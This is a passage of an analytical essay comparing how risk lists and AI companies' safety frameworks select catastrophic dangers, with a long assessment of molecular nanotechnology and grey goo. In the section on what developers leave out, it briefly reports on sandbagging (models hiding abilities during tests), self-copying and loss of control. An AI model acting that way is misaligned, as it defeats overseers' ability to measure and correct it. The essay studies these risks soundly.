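The list excludes a danger for any of three reasons. Its impact might be too limited, as with tsunamis. Another entry might already cover it, as climate change and ecological collapse cover population growth. Or people might be unable to do anything about it, as with a nearby gamma-ray burst, a blast of radiation from a dying star. The last reason makes sense for a list meant to prompt action, but it is unrelated to how dangerous something is, so a danger's absence doesn't necessarily mean it was judged to be small.

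To find candidates, a team led by Seth Baum looked for publications that surveyed at least three global dangers. They found 40, and could get hold of 22, to which they added ten World Economic Forum reports that they counted as one source. They then recorded which dangers each source mentioned, and did the same for the websites of 19 organisations:

| Danger | Surveys that mentioned it | Organisations that mentioned it |
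|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 21 | 13 |
| Nuclear war | 18 | 13 |
| Nanotechnology | 13 | 7 |
| AI | 11 | 5 |

So only a decade ago, nanotechnology was the more common entry of the two. The counts measure what writers were paying attention to, and they do so loosely, because the team included almost any passage related to a danger. It counted general discussions of nuclear weapons as nuclear war, for example. The team also found many publications by following references from one to the next, so the counts partly reflect writers who had read each other.

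A place in the literature was neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for inclusion. The dangers of high-energy physics came up in at least 13 surveys, about as many as nanotechnology, yet the final list has no entry for them. At two workshops, experts on risk and finance removed nothing and added "global system collapse", a worldwide economic or social breakdown, though they agreed that there was little research yet to verify how bad it would be.

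Global Challenges classed AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology as "emerging" risks, meaning they were not yet advanced enough to pose a severe threat but probably soon would be. It included AI and nanotechnology for different reasons. Armstrong, who wrote the chapter on the individual risks, considered extremely intelligent AI unusual because it was more likely to cause extinction than a lesser disaster. With nanotechnology, he worried mostly about cheap and rapid production of weapons, possibly including nuclear bombs. In the terms used earlier, AI would open a new route to catastrophe, while nanotechnology would mainly let more people use existing routes.

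The report also gives rough probabilities, which its authors called placeholders. The probabilities cover the next 200 years for extreme climate change and the next 100 for every other danger. At a constant yearly risk, doubling the period nearly doubles a small probability, so an index that used these figures without adjustment would make climate change look about twice as dangerous as it should.

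The people thanked for their help included Ord, Sandberg, Kennette Benedict of the *Bulletin* and Eric Drexler, the engineer who did most to popularise molecular nanotechnology. The field is small, and the same people advise on several of its lists, so two lists that both place nanotechnology beside nuclear war may largely reflect the same opinion.

Nanotechnology soon disappeared from the Global Challenges Foundation's reports. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2020* had a chapter on AI but none on nanotechnology. By *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, the list had shrunk from twelve risks to five: climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, near-Earth asteroids, and AI in military decision-making. The 2026 chapter on AI is about systems that help commanders decide, whereas Armstrong was worried about machines that nobody could control.

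The foundation has also dropped its chapters on pandemics and supervolcanoes, and few people would say that the danger of a pandemic has passed since 2015, so the loss of the nanotechnology chapter doesn't mean the foundation now thinks nanotechnology is safe. A list of five risks presented as "today's most threatening" has a stricter rule for inclusion than a list of everything that might reach a threshold, even if nobody has written that rule down.

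### The assessment that Congress ordered

The American assessment started from the list of threats in the 2022 Act. The Department of Homeland Security gave the work to a research centre run by RAND. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covered six threats: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes.

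The Act refers to "emerging technologies" and doesn't name AI. According to a footnote in the assessment, the analysts concentrated on AI and on advances in synthetic biology, which they covered under pandemics. The footnote gives no reason for the choice. Nanotechnology would fit the Act's wording just as well, but it isn't one of the six risks assessed. Inclusion therefore depended on both the Act's broad rule and the analysts' much narrower interpretation of its broadest phrase.

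Willis and his colleagues didn't combine the six into an index. They described the worst consequences, the likelihood and the quality of the evidence for each, which makes the comparison between nuclear war and AI unusually clear:

| | Nuclear war | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Worst consequences | Hundreds of millions killed directly and billions indirectly; ecological damage that could cause extinction | Worsens other catastrophic risks; could destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure; could leave people disempowered |
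| Likelihood | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Deeply uncertain |
| Evidence | Direct effects well understood; indirect effects less so, but better studied than many other global risks | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling |

The likelihood row gives little help in ranking the two risks, because it includes an estimate that runs from negligible to over 80%. The large difference between them is in the evidence, and one consequence appears in the assessment's table of remedies. Emergency planners need a reasonably specific idea of how a catastrophe would happen before they know what to store. For nuclear war, the analysts could suggest stockpiling food and medical supplies. For AI, they marked response and recovery "not applicable" because it was too uncertain how a catastrophe would unfold and what it would leave behind.

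The assessment also charts dangers by the geographic extent of their consequences and the quality of the evidence. AI appears on the chart twice, once for its effects on existing risks and once for "unaligned artificial general intelligence", a system with broadly human abilities whose goals conflict with people's. Separate entries are better than one score for AI because the two dangers have different evidence behind them and call for different precautions. However, an official with a fixed budget can't tell from the assessment which of the six dangers to spend it on first. An index would rank them, but its weights would hide how difficult they are to compare.

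### The British register

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. The register's bar for inclusion is much lower than the other two. The Cabinet Office explained in an earlier edition that a risk qualifies if it would have a substantial impact on the country's safety, security or critical systems at a national level. That edition listed 89 risks, including terrorist attacks, floods and droughts, and the 2025 edition also listed 89.

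For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and place it on a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of impact. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* defines likelihood as the percentage chance that the scenario happens at least once during the assessment period, and bases the impact score on seven categories of harm. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* rates a future pandemic as catastrophic in impact and 5–25% likely, in a scenario where up to half the population falls ill with symptoms.

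This approach works well for deciding what hospitals and power companies should prepare for, but it is a poor guide to civilisation-scale threats, partly because its impact scale stops too low. A national power cut already gets the top rating, "catastrophic", so a war that destroys the country cannot be rated any higher. Officials also choose "reasonable" scenarios, meaning ones bad enough to plan for and likely enough to justify the plan, which excludes the extreme scenarios that matter most for existential risk.

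The period also matters, and in the 2023 edition it was five years for accidents and natural hazards and two for deliberate attacks. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 4% chance that a nuclear war would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Spread evenly, that risk would be about 0.26% over five years and 0.1% over two. They expected the danger from AI to build up over decades, which would make it look even smaller over such short periods.

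The British government assesses chronic risks separately from acute ones. An acute risk is a distinct event, such as an explosion or an outbreak, while chronic risks are continuing problems that gradually weaken a country. The government's classified assessment covers the most serious acute risks, according to its response to the country's COVID-19 inquiry (UK Government, 2025). The 2023 register classed AI mainly as a chronic risk, together with climate change and resistance to antibiotics. In July 2025 the government began to publish a separate Chronic Risks Analysis. The 2023 grid included nuclear war only as a "nuclear miscalculation" that didn't involve the United Kingdom. Nanotechnology was not one of the 89 risks.

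AI and nuclear war therefore sit in different documents, and nobody has to compare them. The division between acute and chronic risks suits an ageing population better than it suits AI, which could do damage in either way. Chin treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate catastrophic risks with different routes, and the sudden kind would be acute and the gradual kind chronic. Officials can at least update the register faster when new evidence appears. Since 2025 they have been able to revise individual risks whenever they need to, instead of waiting for the next edition, according to *Navigating Risks in 2025*, a summary by the BCI, a professional body for people who plan for disruption.

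### Rules written for AI

AI companies have also written their own inclusion rules. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve of them published safety frameworks, policies stating which catastrophic dangers they will test their most advanced models for and how they will respond to the results. Meta and OpenAI gave explicit criteria for choosing the dangers.

Meta's framework, from February 2025, has four. A risk has to be:

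- **Plausible.** Someone can identify a causal route to the outcome and describe a scenario that Meta can simulate.
- **Catastrophic.** The outcome would be devastating, on a large scale and possibly irreversible.
- **Net new.** People couldn't bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those perpetrators using existing tools without generative AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** The harm is felt at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop or repair it.

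The Preparedness Framework that OpenAI adopted in April 2025 has nearly the same list, but with "severe" in place of "catastrophic". It also requires a risk to be *measurable*, so that the company can test a model for abilities that closely track the danger.

These criteria have a lot in common with the conditions for ranking a technology beside nuclear war. "Plausible" requires a route to the harm, and "net new" is similar to requiring that the technology add to the total danger. The harm condition is far weaker. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A disaster that killed 8,000 people would qualify, although that is a hundred-thousandth of the 800 million deaths in the 10% threshold. A risk that OpenAI tracks as severe therefore may not be comparable to nuclear war. The criteria also don't address likelihood,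 except by requiring that the route be plausible.

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". A company can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Chin lists the characteristics that the Code uses to help select such risks: they are specific to advanced capabilities, have a significant impact, develop quickly, compound or cascade, are hard or impossible to reverse, and are asymmetric, meaning a few people or events can do a great deal of damage. Speed and irreversibility are considerations, not requirements, so a slow, repairable harm that Meta's last criterion would exclude could still count here. The Code also names four risks outright: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

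### Why nuclear war fails the test

Nuclear war would not belong in either Meta's framework or OpenAI's. The table also includes tests of two dangers that combine AI with nuclear weapons.

| Criterion | Nuclear war | AI helps a small group build a nuclear bomb | AI makes war between nuclear states more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes, though the group would still need the material | Yes |
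| Catastrophic or severe | Yes | Yes, if they set it off in a city | Yes |
| Measurable (OpenAI only) | No, since there is no ability of a model to test | Partly | Hardly, because it depends on how officers and leaders use the system |
| Net new | No | Yes, if the group couldn't have done it otherwise | No |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Nuclear war fails on "net new" because governments could start one long before generative AI existed. The criteria are reasonable for a company that makes AI models, which needs to know what its models add to the world's dangers and can do little about warheads. But a danger's inclusion in one of these frameworks doesn't show how it compares with nuclear war, because nuclear war, the strongest candidate for any list of the worst dangers, could not qualify.

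The "net new" criterion in the last column is a more serious problem, because it depends on whether an outcome was possible before, regardless of how probable it was. It covers a technology that opens a new route to harm and, because it mentions perpetrators and cost, one that lets more people take an old route. It misses a pure risk factor, such as AI in warning systems that makes nuclear war more likely. Leaders could have started the same war without AI, so on a literal reading the danger isn't new. Yet the Global Challenges Foundation chose this kind of danger as its only entry for AI in 2026. Someone who read only the foundation's report and someone who read only the companies' frameworks would have almost opposite ideas of why AI is dangerous.

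A developer could fix this by asking whether AI makes the outcome possible *or substantially more likely*. That question would be hard to answer, because companies can test whether a model explains how to grow a virus but not how much a chatbot raises the chance of war.

### What developers leave out

Having criteria doesn't guarantee that a company applies them. In 2025 Meta's framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not loss of control, which arguably meets all four of Meta's criteria. At its worst it would be catastrophic, it can't happen without AI, and it is irremediable almost by definition, because people cannot regain control. Only its plausibility is in doubt. Meta could reasonably have said that nobody had described a convincing route, but the European Code, which Meta declined to sign, names loss of control as one of its four dangers. Chin also notes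 that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes advanced autonomous behaviour among the threats its members agree on.

In April 2025 OpenAI tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that can improve itself. It put several other abilities in a second group for further research because, it said, they didn't yet meet the criteria. These included help with nuclear and radiological weapons, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, and sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do during tests. Sandbagging shows the problem with requiring a danger to be measurable. The better a model is at hiding its abilities, the more dangerous it is and the harder the danger is to measure, so a company could leave sandbagging in the second group even as the danger grew.

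*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation SaferAI, examined all twelve frameworks and found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for dangers nobody had yet identified. The frameworks mostly stick to categories fixed in advance, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and don't describe a process for noticing a new one. An inclusion rule is of little use unless someone is responsible for proposing new candidates, as a biologist might propose mirror life to the *Bulletin*'s board.

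Their study is itself a composite index, and a good example of how to publish one. They adapted 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company on every criterion, producing 780 scores with quotations and reasons. The totals ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. They also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score of an imaginary company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion. The ceilings for the four parts of the index are 75%, 54%, 47% and 39%, which average 54%, so readers can see that the parts seem to count equally. If governance, which has the highest ceiling, counted double, the overall ceiling would be 58%.

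As with warheads, the proxy is imperfect. Stelling and her colleagues scored companies on their written commitments rather than their conduct, and looked more at whether a commitment existed than at how good it was. A careful company with a vague document would therefore score badly. They acknowledge this, and also that low scores may be natural in a field this young. The low scores are stronger evidence that the companies have made few commitments outsiders can hold them to than that the companies are careless.

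Their other findings also bear on the harm condition. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Several judged their own risk relative to their competitors'. If each company allows what the others already allow, standards could fall across the industry without any company appearing to lower its own. Stelling and colleagues also found revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific. Without a published log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company dropped a danger because it learned something new or because addressing the danger was inconvenient.

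These lists now have legal consequences. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, though it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of fines makes the companies' promises more credible, but it also gives them a reason to promise less, because a company that leaves loss of control off its list can't break a commitment about it. The European approach of naming a few risks that every signatory must assess protects better against such omissions, provided that someone other than the companies keeps the list up to date.

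## Does nanotechnology meet the conditions

The word "nanotechnology" covers two very different things, and only one has ever been seriously considered as an existential risk alongside nuclear war. The other, ordinary kind is already on sale. It consists of materials made on the scale of roughly a nanometre, a billionth of a metre, in one dimension (very thin coatings), two (nanotubes) or all three (nanoparticles). Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering preferred the plural "nanotechnologies" in their 2004 report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, because these activities have only their tiny scale in common.

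Some experts at a workshop thought nanotubes and other nanoparticles might be hazardous in unpredictable ways, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003). The most worrying precedent is asbestos, whose fine fibres lodge in the lungs. The World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year to asbestos at work, or ten million over fifty years at that rate. A toll that size would reach the lowest threshold for a global catastrophe, but slowly, and governments could stop the exposure by banning the material, since nanotubes can't replicate themselves. The safety of these materials is a job for chemical regulators, and The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* describes it as the only issue in nanotechnology policy on which a broad consensus seemed to be forming.

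The existential argument concerns only molecular nanotechnology, the proposed machines that would build things by placing atoms or molecules precisely.

### The argument in four premises

The argument began when Drexler proposed "assemblers" in *Engines of Creation* (1986). These devices would guide chemical reactions by positioning reactive molecules precisely. An assembler that could build almost anything could also build another assembler. Drexler warned that artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything might outcompete real ones, spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days, perhaps after a simple laboratory accident. This became known as the grey goo problem, though Freitas preferred the term "global ecophagy", meaning the eating of the whole living environment, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000).

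Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the subject to a much wider public in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He worried that knowledge alone might one day let small groups or individuals use genetics, nanotechnology or robotics to cause destruction on the scale of nuclear weapons.

Bostrom also argued in his 2002 paper that a destructive nanorobot would be considerably easier to develop than a worldwide system for stopping one, so attackers would probably have the advantage for a time. He listed the sudden disasters that might end in extinction roughly in order of probability, but stressed that the order was only a basis for discussion. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, ahead of nuclear war, and badly programmed superintelligence fourth.

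Together they give an argument with four premises:

1. Precise molecular machines are possible, and someone will build them.
2. The machines could copy themselves, or make weapons cheaply.
3. States or individuals would misuse the machines or lose control of them.
4. Defences would fail.

### Could anyone build the machines?

Molecular machines of some kind are possible, because every cell contains them. Ribosomes join amino acids in the order set by genetic instructions, and some bacteria copy themselves in 15 to 20 minutes. Drexler's critics doubted that anyone could build a different kind, with stiff parts made of materials such as diamond, that works without the water and chemistry that living cells depend on.

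The most prominent critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow molecules of carbon. In 2001 he described two obstacles. An assembler would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms involved in a reaction, and there wouldn't be room for them (the "fat fingers" problem). The atoms would also stick to the fingers that carried them (the "sticky fingers" problem).

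Rudy Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003) introduced the two men's exchange of letters in *Chemical & Engineering News*. Drexler replied to Smalley that he had never proposed machines with fingers for holding individual atoms. His machines would need no such fingers, just as enzymes and ribosomes don't, because they would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours.

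Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from. He argued that an assembler that used enzymes would need water, and could never make silicon crystals, steel or most of the other materials of modern technology. One that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that conveyors and mechanical arms would replace the water. They would bring the right molecules together in the right position and keep the wrong ones apart, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. He expected each device to complete around a million steps a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer.

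Smalley wasn't persuaded. He agreed that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one, and that very few reactions might be reliable enough for an assembler.

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because his designs didn't use them. Smalley's point about the wrong reactions is stronger, but it shows that the chemistry would be hard, not that it's impossible. Drexler's figures came from calculations that no one had tested by building the machines. An article in The New Atlantis (2004) claimed that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler in the dozen years since he set out the details. This is weak support for his designs, because a design nobody can yet build is hard to refute.

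Other scientists objected to the comparison with ordinary machinery. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* points out that pictures of tiny submarines look absurd to a physicist because human-scale engineering can't simply be shrunk. At the nanoscale, surrounding molecules constantly batter every part, and surfaces tend to stick together. Drexler proposed making the parts stiff and keeping stray molecules out, but this protects machines in a sealed factory far better than machines gathering material from soil.

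The two British academies reported in 2004 finding no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating mechanical nanorobots in the foreseeable future. Many participants at their 2003 workshop thought such machines were probably physically impossible.

The most careful official review came from the United States. In 2003 Congress asked for a study of whether people could manufacture materials and devices by molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves without anyone positioning them. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) concluded that this was possible for products of up to moderate complexity. It also went beyond that question to consider the more ambitious factories Drexler had in mind.

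The committee stressed that simple self-assembly has no way to correct mistakes, so the chance of a serious one rises with the number of parts. Freitas estimated that the smallest replicator able to live off biological matter would contain about 70 million atoms. If each atom had a one-in-a-million chance of being misplaced, the average replicator would contain 70 mistakes. Living cells and ordinary factories avoid this problem by checking parts and discarding bad ones, and a replicator would have to do the same.

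The committee neither endorsed nor rejected Drexler's case for his factories. It said that researchers could calculate the speed, error rate and efficiency of such systems in theory but could not predict them reliably, because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas. It compared his work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket, which preceded the first satellite by 54 years, and with studies of space elevators, which nobody has built. The committee wanted funding to go to researchers who could produce experiments.

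### What exists in 2026

Those experiments have made progress, but little of it towards a machine that copies itself. In 1989 Don Eigler of IBM spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on a very cold metal surface. In 2003 a Japanese team used mechanical force alone to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back. Five years later some of the same researchers wrote the letters "Si" in atoms at room temperature in about an hour and a half.

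The National Research Council described another method, in which a microscope's tip removes chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface so that other atoms can attach in the gaps. Australian researchers had already used it to place single phosphorus atoms in silicon. In December 2025 an Australian company, Silicon Quantum Computing, reported a small eleven-qubit quantum processor built around phosphorus atoms it had positioned this way. This is an industrial use of atomic precision, but the finished chip can't build anything.

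Speed is a large part of the gap. At a hundred atoms an hour, one machine would need about 80 years to assemble a 70-million-atom replicator. Freitas estimated that a replicator could copy itself in 100 seconds, assuming arms that each make a million placements a second, which is tens of millions of times faster.

Chemists have also built molecules that do simple assembly work. In 2013 a group led by David Leigh at the University of Manchester made one that joined three amino acids in a set order. It took about 36 hours, while a ribosome can add more than ten amino acids per second.

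Some artificial systems can copy themselves, but only with a lot of help from researchers. In 2021 American researchers reported that small clusters of frog cells could sweep loose cells into piles that grew into new clusters and did the same. The researchers had to supply the loose cells, and the process died out after a few generations. In early 2026 a group in Cambridge, England, described a short RNA molecule that can make both itself and its complementary strand, but in separate reactions, with very low yields, and from ingredients the scientists provide. Neither system can find its own raw materials in the wild, as grey goo would have to.

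AI has made the biological side of this work much easier. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing new proteins and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for predicting protein structures with AI. In 2025 Baker's group reported enzymes it had designed from scratch with AI tools. Drexler's 2003 plan started with molecular machines in solution, which people would use to build more capable ones until the solution was no longer needed. AI is speeding up that first stage, but designed proteins still mostly work in water, where Smalley was willing to accept that precise chemistry was possible. For dry, diamond-like machines, the main problem is still the one the National Research Council identified, which is that researchers can calculate that a structure would be stable without knowing how to make it.

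It is hard to tell whether better design tools have changed expert expectations, because the recent forecasting surveys have no question about when molecular manufacturing might arrive. Forecasters who mentioned nanobots were mostly making a prediction about AI, which is weak evidence of what people in laboratories expect to build.

The first premise is unproven but not refuted. No known law of physics rules out molecular manufacturing, but nobody has built a machine that comes close to it.

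### Could replicators eat the biosphere?

Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, granted the first premise for the sake of argument and asked how fast replicators could destroy the living world. A replicator of 70 million atoms weighs about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, and all the carbon in living things weighs about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. Turning that carbon into replicators would take about 109 doublings. If each doubling took 100 seconds, a single machine and its copies could finish in about three hours. Freitas's own figure is closer to two hours, because he assumed that each new machine starts work before it is complete. He then looked for what would slow the process.

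Distance limits how quickly replicators could spread. Replicators drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second would need about a month to cover the Earth from a single starting point, but only six hours if someone released them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites. Distance therefore offers some protection against an accident but very little against a well-organised attack.

The supply of raw materials could also slow nanomachines down. Existing designs contain up to 41 times as much sulphur by weight as living things or rocks. Waiting for sulphur would stretch the three hours to about five days at worst, and a careful designer might use less of it.

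Available energy limits what replicators could consume. Ordinary rock provides less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre from its natural radioactivity, while typical nanomachine designs need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre. Living matter supplies both carbon and fuel, so the main fear is that replicators would consume the biosphere, not the whole planet.

Freitas considered heat the most restrictive of these physical limits. Building a kilogram of carbon-rich machinery would probably release about 100 million joules (100 megajoules), and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. If *E* is the heat released during the last doubling, the shortest time that doubling can take without the surface getting hotter than temperature *T* is

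t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − P)

where R is the Earth's radius, ε measures how well the surface radiates, σ is a physical constant and P is the power arriving from the Sun. A hotter Earth radiates much more, so faster replication requires a hotter planet:

| Average surface temperature | Last doubling at 100 megajoules per kilogram | Last doubling at 0.1 megajoules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 12°C, about 4°C of warming | About 20 months | About 14 hours |
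| 27°C | About 4 months | About 3 hours |
| 100°C, when water boils | About 12 days | About 17 minutes |

To keep the average temperature below 27°C, replicators would have to slow their growth once they weighed about 50 million tonnes, or 0.001% of all living matter. Starting from a single machine, they could reach that mass in less than three hours. The 17 or so further doublings needed to consume the rest would take about seven months. Replicators could hide by growing even more slowly, but if they ate too slowly, new growth might replace what they consumed. The threshold for this is somewhere between 0.4% and 10% of living matter a year.

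The heat limit is uncertain because it depends on how efficient the machines are. The last column of the table uses an efficiency that Drexler thought possible in theory, at which heat hardly slows replication. Freitas replied that nobody knew how to design such an efficient machine, and that one able to digest every kind of living matter would probably be especially inefficient. His reply is a reasonable guess about engineering rather than a physical limit.

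He was more convincing about accidents. A machine that could eat any living thing and copy itself outdoors would have to meet many difficult requirements at once, so he thought it very unlikely to emerge by accident. The most plausible near-term danger he described was a simpler replicator that eats one uniform, widespread material, such as tyre rubber or the tar in roads. Losing the world's roads would be a disaster, but people could survive it.

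### From accidents to arms races

In 2004 Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, and Drexler published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". Drexler (2004) summarised the paper in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, writing that molecular manufacturing doesn't need self-replicating machines and that systems without them would be simpler and more efficient. The useful product would be a nanofactory, a box of fixed machinery that takes in prepared chemicals and turns out finished goods. Like a car factory, it couldn't survive in a forest. Anyone who wanted grey goo would have to design it deliberately, and it would have no commercial use.

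This is a good answer to the fear of an accident. Bostrom had already suggested similar precautions in 2002, such as making replicators depend on a chemical that doesn't exist in nature. But a factory that can't replicate out of control can still copy itself when its owner tells it to. Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, set out to show that his design could copy itself. Somebody who stole one unrestricted nanofactory could soon have thousands.

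*Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003) proposed central control over what each nanofactory could make. This might stop a terrorist from making weapons at home, as long as nobody broke the controls, but the governments that owned the controls could still make weapons for the armies they already have.

Drexler told Smalley in 2003 that, in a competitive world, failing to develop molecular manufacturing would amount to "unilateral disarmament". The next year he complained that fear of grey goo had diverted attention from competition between states. A contributor to an internet discussion of Freitas's paper in 2000, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, expected the first military products to be better versions of familiar weapons, such as jet fighters made of diamond-like material, followed by huge numbers of nuclear weapons. The contributor thought humanity would have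 to survive those weapons before anyone could release replicators.

The military worry comes from how fast a nanofactory could copy itself. Drexler calculated that one could make its own weight in products in about 1,000 seconds. Starting with a one-kilogram factory, 30 doublings would give about a million tonnes of factories in little more than eight hours. Energy supply would limit the growth before then, because at 100 megajoules a kilogram, the last doubling alone would require about 50 trillion watts, more than twice the rate at which the world uses energy. But a single large power station producing a billion watts could supply enough energy for about 860 tonnes of products a day, so a country might multiply its conventional forces in months without building any new steelworks or shipyards.

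Nuclear weapons would be harder to make than the online contributor implied. A nanofactory rearranges atoms but can't turn one element into another, so the uranium or plutonium for a bomb would still have to come from somewhere else. But cheap, precise machinery might make it much easier to enrich uranium in secret, which would weaken one of the barriers that let outsiders know how many states have nuclear weapons.

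Bostrom thought a nanotechnology arms race might be less stable than the nuclear one. Each side would have a strong incentive to keep building, and in a crisis each might gain by striking first. Inspectors can look for missile silos and reactors, but a small factory that could start producing weapons at short notice is much harder to find. This situation is close to the "safe first strike" scenario in his later vulnerable world hypothesis.

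The third premise is therefore fairly plausible if the first two are true. States have usually turned powerful manufacturing technology to military use, and two rivals who fear each other could do so without unusual malice. Participants in the 2008 Oxford survey seem to have had a similar view, since they rated extinction from nanotechnology weapons ten times as likely as extinction from a nanotechnology accident.

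### Would defences fail?

Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring could detect every attack he examined early enough for defenders to respond. He suggested using infrared satellites to look for unexplained heat, taking samples from land, sea and air, and preparing defensive nanorobots in advance.

Some of his own numbers are less reassuring. In one scenario, airborne replicators called "grey dust" take carbon from the air and energy from sunlight, multiplying until they block out the Sun. If the time needed to spread is ignored, a single machine of the smallest practical design could multiply enough to darken the whole sky in about two days. Instruments that measure sunlight would detect the dust once it reached about 1% of that amount, only three and a half hours before full darkness.

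Dust monitors like those in computer-chip factories might one day detect a concentration a million times lower. Even that would give only about 14 hours' warning, because the dust multiplies a hundredfold every three and a half hours. Freitas proposed a defensive fleet of nanorobots carrying very fine nets, launched from a million sites with 88 kilograms at each. One sweep of the atmosphere would take about 24 hours. The defenders could still win, because the dust would grow much more slowly once it blocked its own sunlight, but only if they had built and distributed the fleet beforehand.

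Freitas also considered an attacker who wanted to destroy living things and didn't care about turning them into more machines. The replicators would multiply quietly and then all attack at once. While they were multiplying, defenders would have several advantages, since it usually takes fewer resources to disable a complicated machine than to build one. Of these, only advance preparation would remain fully effective once the attack began. He imagined catching an infestation early with about 10²¹ monitoring robots that would inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. They would need only about ten billion watts, the output of ten large power stations, but governments would have to agree to put machines inside every living creature.

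Joy thought a defensive shield might itself be extremely dangerous, because it could malfunction and attack the biosphere as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He proposed instead to "relinquish" the dangerous technologies (Hughes 2007, *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*), and the campaign group ETC called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research. Freitas and Merkle (2004) replied in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that attempts to block the research would fail and would mainly slow down the responsible groups who might develop defences.

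That is a fair objection to a ban on the whole field, which would also have stopped work on useful materials and medicines. It is weaker against Freitas's own narrower proposal in 2000, a moratorium on building any non-biological machine that forages and copies itself. Manufacturing doesn't need such machines, so banning them would give up almost nothing, and researchers could still study them in computer simulations. The ban would also give inspectors a simple rule, because nobody would have a legitimate reason to own one.

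Whether defences would fail depends mostly on who develops the technology first and how long the others take to catch up. Freitas assumed that defenders would have nanotechnology as advanced as the attackers', while Bostrom expected attackers to develop it first. No evidence can settle this, because neither the attackers' nor the defenders' machines exist.

### The four conditions

Molecular nanotechnology could do as much harm as nuclear war if it worked as Drexler and Bostrom feared. Replicators that consumed the biosphere or blocked out the Sun would threaten extinction. Cheap nanotechnology weapons are more likely to cause a global catastrophe than an existential one, because a war between powers that had them could, like most wars, leave survivors able to rebuild.

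The route is incomplete because nobody has shown how to take the first step. The later steps, which all depend on it, are unusually detailed for a speculative technology. Freitas even calculated how thick a shield grey dust would need against ultraviolet light. Still, nobody has as good a reason to reject the first step as physicists had to reject the strangelet scenario.

The technology adds almost nothing to total danger today because it doesn't exist. If people built it, it could add danger in all three ways a technology can: replicators would be a new way to cause a catastrophe, stolen nanofactories would let more people make weapons, and an arms race would make war between existing powers more likely. The arms race seems the most credible of these because it requires neither free-living replicators nor a suicidal attacker.

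The case for nanotechnology is weakest on likelihood. Each of the four premises matters only if the earlier ones are true. To produce the 2008 survey's 5% chance of extinction from nanotechnology weapons, the premises would need an average probability of about 47% each, given the ones before. That seems high for the first premise, if it means a working nanofactory by 2100, and for the last, if it means defences so poor that nobody survives. An estimate much lower than 5% would be easier to defend, though there is no good basis for choosing a specific number.

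Molecular nanotechnology meets the harm condition in theory, but no one has demonstrated the first step toward that harm, and there is no sign that the danger is near. It therefore doesn't currently count as an existential risk alongside nuclear war, which could happen this year with weapons that already exist.

### Why nanotechnology left the lists

There are two obvious explanations for its disappearance from risk indicators. Either scientists answered the argument, or the technology failed to arrive.

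The dates count against the explanation that organisations dropped nanotechnology because the grey goo argument had been refuted. Freitas published his limits on grey goo in 2000, and Phoenix and Drexler published their response in 2004. Yet the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* was still watching nanotechnology in 2007, and the Global Challenges Foundation still listed it in 2015. Both were concerned mainly about weapons, which the answers to grey goo barely addressed. Neither organisation has said that it dropped nanotechnology because of a refutation.

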